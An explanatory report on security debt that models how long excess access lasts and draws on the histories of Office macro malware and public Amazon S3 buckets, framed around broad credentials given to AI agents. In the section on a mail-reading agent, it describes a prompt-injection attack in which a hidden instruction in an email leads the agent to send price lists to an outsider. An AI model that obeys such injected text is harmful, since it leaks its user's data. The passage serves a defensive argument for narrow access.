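# Security debt from the rapid adoption of AI agents, and how organizations reduce it

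## What security debt is and how its reduction is measured

Security debt is exposure to attack that an organization knows about, or could find out about, and leaves in place because removing it now would take time or be inconvenient. Examples include an unpatched server and a former contractor's password that still works. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail program or a file store, using access that someone has given it. Broad access makes an agent quick to set up and useful on its first day, and people tend to put off the extra work of narrowing it, which adds to security debt. They did much the same with office macros, cloud storage and software build systems, which provide a record of how long such exposure lasts and what shortens it.

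### From technical debt to security debt

The debt metaphor comes from programming. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Ward Cunningham (1992) wrote, "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." The interest is the time programmers later lose to imperfect code, and the repayment is a rewrite. Cunningham accepted a little debt because it speeds development, provided the team repays it promptly.

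Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the software-testing company Veracode, applied the idea to security in 2011. That year, Veracode's *A Financial Model for Application Security Debt* defined the debt as the vulnerabilities latent in an application. The "interest rate" depends on things the developers do not control, such as how much attackers want to get in and what a breach costs. The model prices the debt as expected loss, which is the likelihood of a breach times its cost. For a financial company with 100,000 records, a 15.5% yearly chance of a breach through one common type of flaw, at $248 a record, gives an expected loss of $3,844,000 a year. The inputs were survey averages, and the post describes the chain of estimates as tenuous. It adds that a software vendor that bears no breach costs has passed most of its security debt on to its customers.

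Researchers have not settled on a definition of security debt. Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari (2025) say in *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* that the concept is not well defined. In *Defining Security Debt*, Kruke, Martini and colleagues (2024) treat it as a subset of technical debt that includes any design or implementation choice that hinders, or might hinder, a system's security goal. For *Security Debt in Practice*, Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood (2025) interviewed 22 software practitioners in ten countries and traced security debt to postponed security work. They include debt that people take on deliberately to ship sooner and debt they accumulate without noticing, which is a good reason for a definition to cover exposure an organization could discover as well as exposure it already knows about.

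Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) counts known vulnerabilities as security debt when they remain unresolved for more than a year. The one-year cut-off is a convention, since a newer flaw is just as exploitable as an older one. By this measure, 82% of organizations carried security debt, up from 74% a year earlier. The data come from 1.6 million applications tested on Veracode's platform, so they describe organizations that already test their software. Veracode also sells products for fixing the flaws its tests find.

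### Where the metaphor fails

*Security Debt* (Geer and Wysopal, 2013) compares security debt to a loan that someone hostile has bought and can call in at the worst possible time. A bank, by contrast, lends on a schedule and wants its money back. People run into ordinary bugs by accident, but an attacker searches for vulnerabilities and chooses when to exploit them.

Security debt may also never lead to harm. In *Bad code isn’t Technical Debt, it’s an unhedged Call Option*, Steve Freeman (2010) relays Chris Matts's comparison of messy code to selling a call option, which fits this possibility better than debt does. The seller of a call option takes a fee now and promises to deliver goods later at a fixed price if the buyer asks. If the buyer never asks, the seller comes out ahead. If the buyer asks after the market price has soared, a seller with no goods in stock must buy them at that price.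 The comparison also works for access. A company that opens all its mail to an agent gets the convenience at once, and perhaps nothing bad ever happens, in which case narrowing the access would have taken hours and brought no benefit. One reader of the post objected that options expire and unpaid debts do not. Some access permissions have an end date, but many do not.

In InfoQ's *Is Unhedged Call Options a Better Metaphor for Bad Code?* (2014), Freeman adds that a code base is a portfolio of such options. Most calls cost little, but occasionally a big change makes many of them expensive at once. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects something similar for software in general. In May 2026, its Ollie Whitehouse warned of a "forced correction" as AI helps skilled people exploit old weaknesses at scale, Computer Weekly reported. According to The Record, flaws that would once have surfaced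 over years could surface much faster, and organizations would then have to install a rush of updates.

### An agent that reads mail and files

A sales manager wants an agent to summarize each morning's mail and find the contracts that customers mention. The agent needs a credential (also called a secret), which is a password, key or token that grants access to whoever holds it. The manager's own password would work, but it would let the agent do everything the manager can. The usual method is OAuth, a standard for letting one application act in another. The manager clicks "Allow" on a consent screen, and this approval is the OAuth grant. The mail service then issues a token, which is a credential for a program. A token usually has a defined scope, the set of actions and data it covers, and sometimes an expiry date. The scope might be reading mail, or reading, sending and deleting it.

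Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. This task needs read access to one mailbox and one folder. Suppose the default setting instead gives the agent full control of the mailbox and of every file the manager can open, and the manager accepts it. The agent works well, but the access it doesn't need is security debt. Boufaied and colleagues list neglect of least privilege among the design shortcuts that leave software vulnerable. The grant is also a standing permission, which stays in force until somebody removes it, even if the manager stopped using the agent months ago.

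Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For example, a small program called an MCP server connects an agent to a file store and gives it a list of operations, such as searching for a file, opening it or sharing it with an outsider. Connecting another system can take only minutes, and each connection may add another credential.

Excess scope is dangerous in an agent because of prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text in a web page, message or file as instructions. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of the mail as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore send the manager an ordinary-looking message with a hidden instruction to find the price lists and mail them to an outside address. An agent with the broad grant can comply. An agent with read-only scope is just as easy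 to fool, but it lacks the most direct way of sending anything out. The company can reduce the debt by revoking (cancelling) the credential and issuing a narrower one if the agent is still in use. Rotation, which replaces a credential with a new one, locks out anyone who has stolen the old one but does not reduce scope if the new token is just as broad.

### Survival curves and half-lives

Now suppose the company finds 100 excess grants and wants to know how fast it removes them. It can plot the share still in force against the age of the grants. This is a survival curve, and the remediation half-life is the age at which the curve reaches 50%. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023), a study of how long publicly catalogued vulnerabilities last in software projects, formally defines the curve as S(t), the probability that the event, here the fix, has not happened by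 time t.

Grants still open when the study ends are hard to measure because the study shows only how long they have lasted so far. Statisticians call such cases right-censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Przymus and colleagues use, counts each case for as long as it was observed. It calculates the share of observed cases that survived each period and multiplies these shares together.

Say the company observes all 100 grants through their first month and revokes 10, so 90% survive. Of those 90, 30 are so new that the study ends when they are a month old, which leaves 60 under observation in their second month. The company revokes 12 of these, so 80% survive. The estimated two-month survival rate is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%. Treating the 30 new grants as two-month survivors would give 78%, and excluding them would give 69%.

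Many reported figures are the average or median of closed cases only. If the company revokes 40 of its 100 grants, typically within two weeks, and leaves the other 60 alone for a year, it can truthfully report a median time to revocation of two weeks, even though its half-life is over a year. It could even improve the median by giving up on the hard cases, which would then never be counted. In a worked example by the Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, the closed vulnerabilities had a mean of about 70 days and a median of 20, and both figures left out the open ones. The omission can be large. *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story*, from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, reports that 52% of test findings are never fixed.

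Medians from academic studies also need careful reading, because they depend on which cases are included. Przymus and colleagues report a median of 34 days to fix a vulnerability, but they kept only cases fixed within 365 days of publication, about 62,800 of 97,700. None of those cases could have become security debt by Veracode's definition. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) studied 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a median of 7.6 days from that evidence to a patch, based on only the 59 cases where a dated patch clearly came after the evidence. They had no patch date for 3,168 of the vulnerabilities and rightly left those intervals open.

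Veracode uses survival analysis and finds that flaws have a half-life of 243 days, with about 42% still open after one year, 28% after two and 10% after five. It also excludes false fixes, in which developers scanned the wrong files and then rescanned the right ones, making thousands of findings appear fixed at once. The top 0.01% accounted for more than a tenth of all closed findings.

### A stock-and-flow model

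A half-life gives the speed at which exposures disappear. How many the company has at any moment depends also on how fast new ones arrive. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, write the bookkeeping for vulnerabilities as old stock, plus arrivals, minus fixes. In the simplest version people create *a* new exposures a month and remove existing ones at a constant rate *r*. The stock S then changes by a − rS a month, and it stops changing when the two terms are equal:

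S = a / r, where r = ln 2 / half-life

The second formula follows because, at a constant rate r, the survival curve is e^(−rt), which falls to one half when rt = ln 2, or about 0.693.

If staff approve 50 excess grants a month and those grants have a half-life of 12 months, r is 0.693 / 12, or about 0.058 a month, and the stock settles at about 866 grants. Starting from zero, the stock reaches half that level after one year and three-quarters after two. If every grant instead expires after three months, the company never holds more than 150 excess grants, the number approved in three months.

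Changing a default lowers *a*, and a clean-up or an expiry date raises *r*. The table shows the effects of some changes, starting from the settled stock of 866.

| Change | New grants a month | Half-life or limit | Stock after one year | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 12 months | 866 | 866 |
| Narrower default | 25 | 12 months | 649 | 433 |
| Continual clean-ups | 50 | 6 months | 541 | 433 |
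| Expiry, new grants only | 50 | 3 months at most | up to 583 | up to 150 |
| Expiry, old grants too | 50 | 3 months at most | up to 150 | up to 150 |

The existing stock, meaning the grants that predate a change, accounts for most of the difference in the one-year column. Even a default that stopped all new excess grants would leave 433 old ones after a year. A single clean-up reduces the existing stock, but it raises *r* only while it lasts. If the company removes 80% of its 866 grants at once and then returns to its old habits, the total falls to about 173 but climbs back to about 520 within a year. The model also explains why, in Veracode's figures, more organizations fell into debt even though the half-life improved from 252 to 243 days: a slightly higher *r* cannot offset a much higher *a*.

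A constant *r* is a mostly optimistic simplification. With a half-life of 243 days, it would leave 35% of flaws open after one year, 12% after two and 0.5% after five, but Veracode measured 42%, 28% and 10%. People fix the easy cases early and the rest linger, as leaked keys do when nobody revokes them. These lingering cases increase the stock, which in the long run equals the arrival rate times the *mean* time open (Little's law). At a constant *r*, the mean is 1.44 times the median. In *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, Stucke (2026) found a mean 10.7 times the median among 1,672 resolved issues from Apache software projects. Those are software issues, not access grants, but if grants had the same ratio, a 12-month median would mean a stock of about 6,400 instead of 866.

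The model also doesn't account for limited staff time. It assumes that a company with twice the stock removes twice as many grants a month. If a team can review only 40 grants a month and receives 50, its backlog grows by 10 every month without limit. This seems to be common. Stucke estimates that 94% of the Apache issues joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. Waiting times can rise sharply well before work arrives that fast. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026), on the Linux kernel, gives the example of a system that is busy 30% of the time. If demand rises to two and a half times its original level, the system is busy 75% of the time and the average wait is seven times as long.

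A team in that position can still choose what to do first. A plain count is a poor guide for this because it weights a grant to read one calendar the same as a grant to send mail in the chief executive's name. When Stucke replayed the Apache record with the most severe issues first and no extra capacity, critical issues spent an estimated 227 fewer days waiting. Tokens with an expiry date avoid the queue because they lapse even if nobody has time to revoke them. The work then shifts to renewals, and a company that renews automatically puts the same grants back into the stock.

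## Office macros, from the first viruses in 1995 to the default block of 2022

Microsoft Office built up its security debt by letting documents contain programs. A macro is a stored series of commands that Word or Excel runs so that users don't have to repeat them by hand. Since Office 97, people have written most macros in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a full programming language. An accountant might use one to collect figures from twenty spreadsheets and lay out the monthly report. Accounting and finance teams use macros regularly, according to ITPro's *'This is a terrible idea'*, and once a report depends on one, switching macros off stops the report. Most people who open Office files don't need macros, and Microsoft tells its users that they can read and edit documents without them.

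The danger came from macros that start by themselves. In the 1990s, a macro named AutoOpen ran every time someone opened the document, even just to look at it (Ducklin, *That didn’t last! Microsoft turns off the Office security*, 2022). The code ran with the reader's own access to the computer, so a stranger who got someone to open a file could do much of what that person could do. This required no software flaw, since macros could use ordinary Office features to download files, start programs and run system commands (Lagadec, *Advanced VBA Macros Attack And Defence*, 2019).

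Lagadec also pointed out that most legitimate macros only change the contents of their own file. Microsoft could therefore apply the principle of least privilege by letting those run freely and requiring a signature or extra authorization for macros that touch the rest of the computer. Instead, a user who wanted a macro to calculate sums in a spreadsheet also had to give it access to the rest of the computer.

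### Concept, Melissa and the first strict default

The first macro virus to spread widely was Concept, in 1995. Until then viruses had traveled in program files, and people could treat documents as harmless. That September, the Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that Microsoft had unwittingly sent the virus to hardware makers on a CD-ROM. Concept did little damage beyond making documents hard to save, but a Microsoft product manager called it "in a sense, a wake-up call." By around 2000, macro viruses accounted for more than half of the infections reported each month, according to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*.

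The Melissa virus appeared on March 26, 1999. When someone opened the infected Word document, the macro used Outlook to mail it to the first 50 entries in that person's address book, so the next victims received it from somebody they knew. The messages overloaded mail servers, and Microsoft suspended outgoing mail for several hours. The FBI put the cost of cleanup and repair at $80 million, according to HSToday's *An $80 Million Cyber Crime in 1999 Foreshadowed Modern Threats*. The organizations that received the virus paid most of that cost.

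Office 97 offered little defense beyond a prompt to enable or disable macros. In *Office 97 Macro Security Recommendations*, Microsoft later conceded that the product lacked the architecture to protect fully against macro viruses and advised worried customers to upgrade. Office 2000's default security level, "High," disabled every macro without a trusted digital signature, as O'Reilly's *Office 2000 Security* describes.

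The strict default seems to have worked, though slowly. Macro viruses declined after 2001, and Szappanos (2014), in *VBA is not dead!*, judged that macro malware had been practically extinct for the previous five years. Customers at the time bought Office in a box and kept it for years, and Lagadec estimates that a change to Office took two or three years to spread widely enough to matter.

### The "Enable Content" button

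Microsoft then made macros easier to enable again. Its *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* explains that earlier versions had often made users answer a security question before they could see a document, and that most dismissed the warning to get on with their work. Office 2007 opened the document at once with its macros off and displayed a bar at the top from which the user could turn them on. Microsoft presented this as secure by default, which was true in the sense that nothing ran until somebody clicked. But the same document's conversion table equates the new default with the old "Medium" level, one step below "High." An employee who would previously have had to lower a security setting could now enable a stranger's macro from inside the file. Office 2010 reduced the process to clicking a single "Enable Content" button.

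Because the document now opened before its macros ran, attackers could use the visible page to persuade readers to enable them. Szappanos describes a blurred transaction report with an arrow showing where to click, supposedly to make the text readable. At least 75 variants of this malware appeared in the first months of 2014. Chantry (2014), at the security company Sophos, reported that macros rose from about 6% of document malware in June 2014 to 28% in July.

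Grooten, in *Macro malware on the rise again* (2014), found it entirely understandable that users clicked to enable macros, because software often disables harmless features for security reasons, and users sometimes have to enable them just to print a file. Approval prompts for AI agents depend on the same kind of click.

The weaker default is probably only part of the reason macros came back, since the revival came seven years after Office 2007. In Lagadec's chronology, attackers spent the quiet years exploiting flaws in Office instead, and Office 2010 introduced a sandbox that made those exploits harder to use. Upgrades were too slow for the timing to separate the sandbox's effect from that of the weaker default, which made macros easier to abuse.

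### An option that few small firms could use

In March 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a way to block macros in files from the internet, with no button for users to override the block. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* reported that 98% of the threats aimed at Office in recent business data used macros. The figure counts detections, not infections. In October Microsoft extended the feature to Office 2013, a change customers had requested more than any other.

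The block stayed off unless somebody turned it on. This was simple for a company with a central IT department, but a small business or home user had to find the right policy or edit the Windows registry, as Ducklin (2022) notes in *Office macro security*. Microsoft turned the block on by default in one restricted edition of Windows, Windows 10 S, according to its *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S*. For everyone else, the exposure from 2016 onward was security debt, because Microsoft and any administrator who followed the news knew about it and had a working remedy.

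Six years later, the option had not solved the problem. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) reports that, according to the security company Expel, macro-enabled Word documents and zipped JavaScript files together started 82% of the incidents that looked like the early stages of ransomware in the first quarter of 2022. The share due to macros alone could be much smaller.

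### The block of 2022 and its two-week reversal

Microsoft first restricted an older macro language, Excel 4.0 (XLM), which dates from 1992. In July 2021, it offered a setting to restrict these macros. According to Microsoft, the first general release with the restriction on by default came out that October, and the business customers who get updates last were due to receive it in July 2022.

The larger change concerned VBA. On February 7, 2022, Kellie_msft's *Helping users stay safe* (2022), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced that Office would block VBA macros from the internet by default. The block relies on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to downloads and email attachments to record that they came from outside. As Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out, when a marked file contains macros, Office checks whether

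- the file is in a folder that the user or company has designated as trusted;
- a trusted publisher has signed the macros;
- an administrator's policy allows or forbids them;
- the user had already enabled this file's macros before the change.

If none of these decides whether the macros can run, Office blocks them and shows a red warning without an "Enable Content" button. A user can still open the file's properties and tick "Unblock," but that takes several steps outside the document. The table compares this default with the earlier ones.

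| Version | Default for an unsigned macro from a stranger |
|---|---|
| Office 97 | User can enable it at a prompt |
| Office 2000 to 2003 | Disabled unless the user lowers the security level |
| Office 2007 | Disabled, but the user can enable it from a bar in the document |
| Office 2010 onward | Disabled, but one click on "Enable Content" runs it |
| Office from 2022 | Blocked, and the user must remove the mark outside the document |

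The fourth check exempted files that someone had already enabled, so a malicious one would still run. The change also applied only to Windows, and people who had bought older versions of Office outright did not get it at the same time as subscribers.

Microsoft began sending the block to preview users on April 12. On July 6 a customer, Vince Hardwick, asked in the comments on the announcement whether the block had disappeared again. Angela Robertson, a Microsoft manager, confirmed that a rollback had started "based on feedback received" and apologized that it had begun before any announcement. No Longer Set's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) reproduces the exchange and the official statement of July 11 that the rollback was temporary.

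Ducklin reports that many of the complaints came from organizations that shared files through cloud services, including Microsoft's own SharePoint and OneDrive. Staff thought of these as internal folders, but Office could treat the files as coming from the internet unless an administrator had listed the servers as trusted. The reversal also hurt some who had prepared for the block. According to ITPro, Hardwick's company had spent time on preparations and paid for a certificate to sign its macros. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the rollback "a terrible idea" and said she had seen countless campaigns use macros against civil society.

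On July 20 Microsoft resumed the rollout and announced clearer documentation on what to do about files on SharePoint or a network share. If better instructions were enough for Microsoft to restore the block after two weeks, many of the objectors probably needed help keeping their own macros working more than they needed to run macros from strangers.

### Where the attackers went

By then, many attackers had already moved away from macros. In *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, the email security company Proofpoint reported that campaigns with macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while those using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. The figures are based on malware campaigns that Proofpoint's researchers had analyzed by hand.

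A container is a file that holds other files, such as an ISO disk image or a RAR archive. Windows put the Mark of the Web on the container when it arrived, but often not on the document inside. Without that mark, which shows that a file came from the internet, Office displayed the old button for enabling macros. Many attackers stopped using documents and put a shortcut or a program in the container instead, which avoided Office's macro rules.

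This is displacement, in which attackers switch to another method when one is blocked. Dataconomy (2022) gives approximate counts behind the percentages: VBA campaigns fell from over 70 to about 21 a month, while container campaigns rose from about 70 to nearly 200. The increase was more than twice the decrease. These counts leave out Excel 4.0 macros, and one campaign can use several kinds of file, so adding them doesn't give the total number of campaigns. Still, they give little reason to think attackers sent less malware.

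HP Wolf Security (2022) saw the same shift in reports from its customers' computers. According to eSecurity Planet, archives delivered 44% of the malware the company recorded in the third quarter of 2022 and Office files 32%, the first time archives had led.

The replacements for macros did not last long either. According to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023), ISO files lost much of their appeal after a Microsoft update in November 2022 fixed part of the problem with the missing Mark of the Web. The use of shortcut files had peaked by September. Attackers then turned to PDFs and to web pages that assemble a malicious file on the victim's computer. One group that had used macros almost exclusively tried up to six methods in a single month.

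Macros, meanwhile, stayed rare. They barely appear in Proofpoint's data for the first three months of 2023. In February 2024, after a campaign spreading malware called Bumblebee used macros, Proofpoint wrote that most criminal groups had "nearly stopped using them." Only five of nearly 230 Bumblebee campaigns since March 2022 had involved macros, according to Vumetric's *Bumblebee malware wakes from hibernation, forgets what year it is* (2024). People with old software still face some risk, and Cisco Talos' *Threat actors using MacroPack* describes suspicious macro documents that could work against them.

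None of these figures shows whether fewer organizations suffered break-ins, because Proofpoint counts attempts. Attackers who have to test a new method every few weeks presumably waste effort and make mistakes. Proofpoint (2023) saw the criminals behind the Emotet malware struggle to adapt, but experienced groups adapted quickly.

### Did the block cause the fall?

Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* attributes the change largely to Microsoft's block. The 66% figure alone can't establish this, because the measurement ended in June 2022, before the VBA block reached the main release of Office on July 27. Business customers on slower update schedules got it in October or the following January. Most potential victims could therefore still enable a macro with one click during the measured period.

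The Excel 4.0 restriction could explain part of the early fall, since it began reaching customers in October 2021. Proofpoint's percentage combines both kinds of macro, so the contribution of each is unclear. For VBA, attackers most likely read the announcement and prepared. At least ten of the groups Proofpoint follows began using shortcut files in or after February 2022, the month of the announcement, and more than half of the 15 that used ISO files started after January. When Microsoft withdrew the block in July, Proofpoint's Selena Larson told ITPro that it had already begun to change attackers' behavior.

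It is hard to tell how much of the change the block caused. A few large groups can shift the totals, as Emotet did in March 2022, when its campaigns caused a spike in Excel 4.0 macros. Proofpoint also finds that criminals copy one another, so a new method can spread because a prominent group has adopted it. There is also no comparison group of attackers who were unaware of the block.

Later events are better evidence that the block, including its announcement, was probably the main cause of the lasting fall in macro attacks, although the 66% figure does not measure its effect. When ISO files and shortcuts became less effective, most attackers tried web pages and PDFs. By then the block had reached nearly all subscribers. If macros had merely gone out of fashion, some attackers should have returned to them. The decline of ISO files after Microsoft's November update is also consistent with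 attackers moving away from file types that Microsoft had restricted.

### Why it took 27 years

The default block came in the summer of 2022, 27 years after Concept, but Microsoft already had a strict default by 2000. It gave much of that up in 2007 for convenience, then took 15 years to restore something comparable. The six years after 2016 are the hardest to excuse, because the block already existed and Microsoft only had to change the default.

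Blocking macros would inconvenience different people from those it protected. Finance departments and makers of macro-based tools would notice a block on the first day and knew whom to call. The losses from macro malware were larger but scattered among organizations that had often never used a macro, and Microsoft did not pay for their cleanup. Veracode made the same point about software vendors in general in 2011. In July, user complaints led Microsoft to suspend within weeks a protection that security specialists had wanted for two decades.

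Why Microsoft acted in 2022 is less clear. Microsoft declined to explain the timing to TechTarget for the article *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*. The announcement, reproduced in donlineuk's *Helping users stay safe* (2022), mentions the move to the cloud, record numbers of remote workers and increasingly successful ransomware. ITPro cites an estimate from the security company Netskope that macro documents leading to malware downloads increased by 37% in 2021. But macros had already dominated attacks on Office in 2016, so the size of the threat can't fully account for the date.

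Subscriptions probably helped Microsoft change the default. When customers kept a boxed copy for years, a new default had little effect for a long time, and a bad one was hard to reverse. In 2022 the block went from the first preview users to the slowest business channel in nine months, even with the interruption. Microsoft could also withdraw it within days when customers objected, which made it much less risky to try.

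## Cloud storage buckets left open to the public

Amazon's cloud storage kept files private by default from the start, while Office lacked a similarly strict default for most of its history. Many owners still made their files public, often without realizing it, and some left them open for years.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, launched the Simple Storage Service, or S3, on March 14, 2006. AWS promised developers storage they could use "at any time, from anywhere on the web," according to the original announcement, reproduced in its *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what’s next* (2026). S3 stores files in containers called buckets. Each bucket's name is unique worldwide and forms part of a web address, so anyone who knows or guesses the name can try to open the bucket. A wrong permission on S3 can therefore expose a file to the whole internet, whereas the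 same mistake on an office file server behind a firewall exposes it to colleagues.

### How a private bucket becomes public

An owner can open a bucket to the public in two main ways, as Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018) explain in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* An access control list (ACL) applies to one bucket or one file and lists who may read or change it. A bucket policy is a set of rules for the whole bucket, or for all the files in it that match a pattern. Either can give the public access unless another rule explicitly denies it, so an owner who checks only one can miss public access granted by the other.

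Access settings can be easy to misread. An access control list can grant access to "Any authenticated AWS user," which sounds like the owner's staff but means anyone with an AWS account. In a policy, an asterisk in the field for who gets access means everyone. AWS's *Security best practices for Amazon S3* advises customers to look for both.

People can also expose a file without changing any permissions. Suppose a developer stores a website's product photos in a bucket and adds a policy that lets anyone read everything in it. A year later, a colleague saves a database backup there because the bucket is handy. The backup is immediately public, and the colleague may never have seen the policy.

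*Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) reports 636 AWS buckets that were closed to the public but had permissions anyone could rewrite, so a stranger could open them. They made up 5% of the private AWS buckets whose permissions the researchers could read. The researchers saw nothing similar at Google or Alibaba and suspect that the complexity of AWS's permissions is the cause. AWS offered more than 100 separate permissions, Google offered 14, and Alibaba had three settings for a bucket.

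Companies make some buckets public on purpose to serve the images on their websites, and researchers do so to share data. Accidental exposure is therefore harder to fix than a missing software update, because nobody can tell from the setting alone whether the owner meant to make the bucket public.

### Twelve years from the first scan to a safer default

In 2011, the security researcher Robin Wood published the results of a small scan for open buckets, according to Continella and colleagues. Owners could have known to check their buckets by then, so accidental exposures count as security debt.

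A run of leaks in 2017 made the problem widely known. A list quoted by TechBeacon names Viacom, Verizon, Dow Jones, Booz Allen Hamilton and Accenture among the affected companies. Fortune (2018) reported that Accenture, a consulting firm whose cloud platform served 92 of the world's 100 largest companies, had left more than 137 gigabytes of data open to the public, including 40,000 unencrypted passwords. A security researcher found the data and told the company.

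Amazon first tried warning customers. In July 2017 it emailed the owners of public buckets about the risks. In November it added an orange label to public buckets, moved them to the top of the owner's list and released a tool for checking permissions. Cable and colleagues found that the share of badly configured AWS buckets dipped in 2017 and 2018 but was rising again within a year. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* says of Amazon's efforts that "none of this seemed to work," though that was an impression rather than a measurement.

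On November 15, 2018, Amazon introduced a stronger remedy, S3 Block Public Access, a setting that overrides every ACL and policy that would allow public access. An administrator can apply it to a single bucket or to a whole account, including existing buckets (AWS, 2018). The setting spares owners from having to find each faulty rule, but customers had to turn it on themselves.

Amazon began blocking public access to all new storage buckets by default in April 2023. It announced the change on December 13, 2022, began the rollout on April 5 and had reached every region by April 28 (AWS, 2023). Buckets created by hand on Amazon's website already had the block by default, and the change extended it to buckets created by scripts and other programs, as AWS's *Heads-Up* explains. Customers can still make a bucket public by deleting the block after they create the bucket, which requires a specific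 permission. Amazon wrote that most applications need neither public buckets nor access control lists (ACLs).

Amazon made the option the default nearly four and a half years after introducing it, compared with six years for Microsoft's macro block. Amazon also left existing buckets unchanged. This spared customers the kind of disruption that made Microsoft suspend its block in 2022, but buckets already opened by mistake stayed open.

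### How many buckets were open, and what was in them

Outsiders can't get a list of all S3 buckets, so researchers have to guess names. Between February and June 2018, Continella and colleagues tried nearly 8.8 million. Most were short letter combinations or variations on dictionary words, and others came from links on popular websites and from records of internet address lookups. They found 240,461 buckets. Of these, 34,145 (14.2%) let anyone list their contents, and 27,492 contained files that anyone could read. The paper's introduction gives a lower public share, 11%, without explaining the difference.

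The researchers didn't open any files, but they noted revealing file names. Of the readable buckets, 249 contained database copies and 169 contained backups. Strangers could also add files to 6,599 buckets, some of which were among the readable ones. The researchers confirmed this by uploading a text file that explained the problem and how to fix it.

A publicly writable bucket can also harm people other than its owner. In February 2018, a Los Angeles Times site served code that used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, because strangers could overwrite files in the site's bucket. Among 5,196 websites that loaded material from S3, researchers found 191 that attackers could tamper with, including one owned by a company that sells background checks.

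Cable and colleagues suspected that guessing simple names missed the worst buckets, so they guessed bucket names with the methods password crackers use to learn how people make up passwords. With these guesses and names from other sources, they found 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. About 173,000 let anyone list their files, and roughly 18,000 of those (10.6%) held sensitive data. The files included 14,400 private keys and 683,000 database copies. One bucket held more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports, from a travel agency.

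They report that their 10.6% is 5.3 times the figure from earlier work. Some of that increase probably comes from a wider search, since their software checks for 60 file name patterns and the 2018 study's table lists nine file extensions. Both studies judged files by name, so they would count a key that no longer worked as sensitive but miss a patient spreadsheet with an ordinary file name. Still, the security company Tenable found a similar rate more recently, with sensitive data in nearly one in ten public buckets in scans between October 2024 and March 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

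Cable and colleagues also report that the problem was getting worse at AWS. Public buckets updated in the past year were four times as likely to have dangerous permissions as those last updated ten years earlier. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because owners of old buckets have had ten years to fix or delete the bad ones, and those that remain may look safer than they were when new.

In October 2020, the team set up 35 decoy buckets on each of the three clouds, all open for reading and writing, to see how quickly strangers would find them. Some had ordinary words as names and others had random strings of up to 16 characters. Unsolicited visits began within 24 hours, and by January the decoys had received 563 requests. None of the visitors tried to write anything. Amazon took four months to warn the researchers that their buckets were open, and Google and Alibaba sent no warning. An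 attacker scanning for open buckets could therefore find one months before an owner who relied on the provider to notice learned that it was open.

Many owners didn't notice even when someone left them a warning. Well-meaning strangers had uploaded warnings to 4,769 public buckets, and 46% of those buckets' owners kept adding files, in some cases for years. Buckets that received a warning in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely as others to be private or gone a month after the researchers' first scan. Those with warnings from 2019 or earlier were less likely to close than unwarned ones, presumably because the owners who read such messages had already acted.

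### What 160 owners did about a leaked key

An open bucket is especially dangerous when it contains credentials for another system. El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, searched for such credentials using a January 2024 index of about 453,000 open buckets at four cloud providers. They downloaded around nine million files of ten types that programmers use for code and settings, and looked for text formatted like an access key or token. They then sent each service a harmless request to see whether it accepted the credential.

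215 secrets still worked. They appeared in only 0.0036% of the distinct files, but a single secret could give broad access. A key from a government body gave access to 230 more buckets, some of which apparently held financial data and backups. Another secret gave control of an organization's CrowdStrike security software, so an intruder could have added accounts and changed what the software ignored.

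The researchers worked with CSIRT.global, a Dutch volunteer group that reports vulnerabilities. They identified the owners of 160 secrets and began emailing them on April 15, 2024. They then checked automatically for five months whether each secret still worked and whether the file and bucket were still open. The table regroups their results by whether the secret remained usable.

| What the owner did | Cases | Did the secret still work? |
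|---|---|---|
| Revoked it and closed both file and bucket | 19 | No |
| Revoked it and closed the file | 18 | No |
| Revoked it only | 33 | No |
| Closed the file only | 19 | Yes |
| Closed both file and bucket | 6 | Yes |
| Nothing | 65 | Yes |

The paper counts 95 of the 160 cases (59%) as fixed, but owners revoked the secret in only 70 (44%), and only 19 took all three measures. The other 90 secrets still worked after five months. In 25 of those cases the owner had hidden the file, but anyone who had already copied the secret could still use it. Visitors reached the decoys so quickly that owners should assume someone copied the secret before the file was hidden.

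Closing the bucket matters less if the owner means it to be public. No owner of a leaked secret can safely skip revoking it, but revocation is also the riskiest step for the business. El Yadmani and colleagues point out that several live systems may use the same key, and revoking it before finding them all can take those systems down. Hiding the file takes a minute and breaks much less. Owners revoked 12 of 13 leaked passwords for Amazon's email service. The government body hid its file within a day of the warning, but a week later the file was public again, probably because an automated process had republished it with the old permissions. The body hid the file a second time but did not revoke the key.

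A median of closed cases also leaves out the secrets that owners had not acted on. Owners acted on 54 secrets by the day after the email, so the median time to a fix among fixed secrets was one day. But they had acted on only 67 of all 160 secrets by day 20, so the half-life was more than 20 days. For revocation, the half-life was longer than the whole five months.

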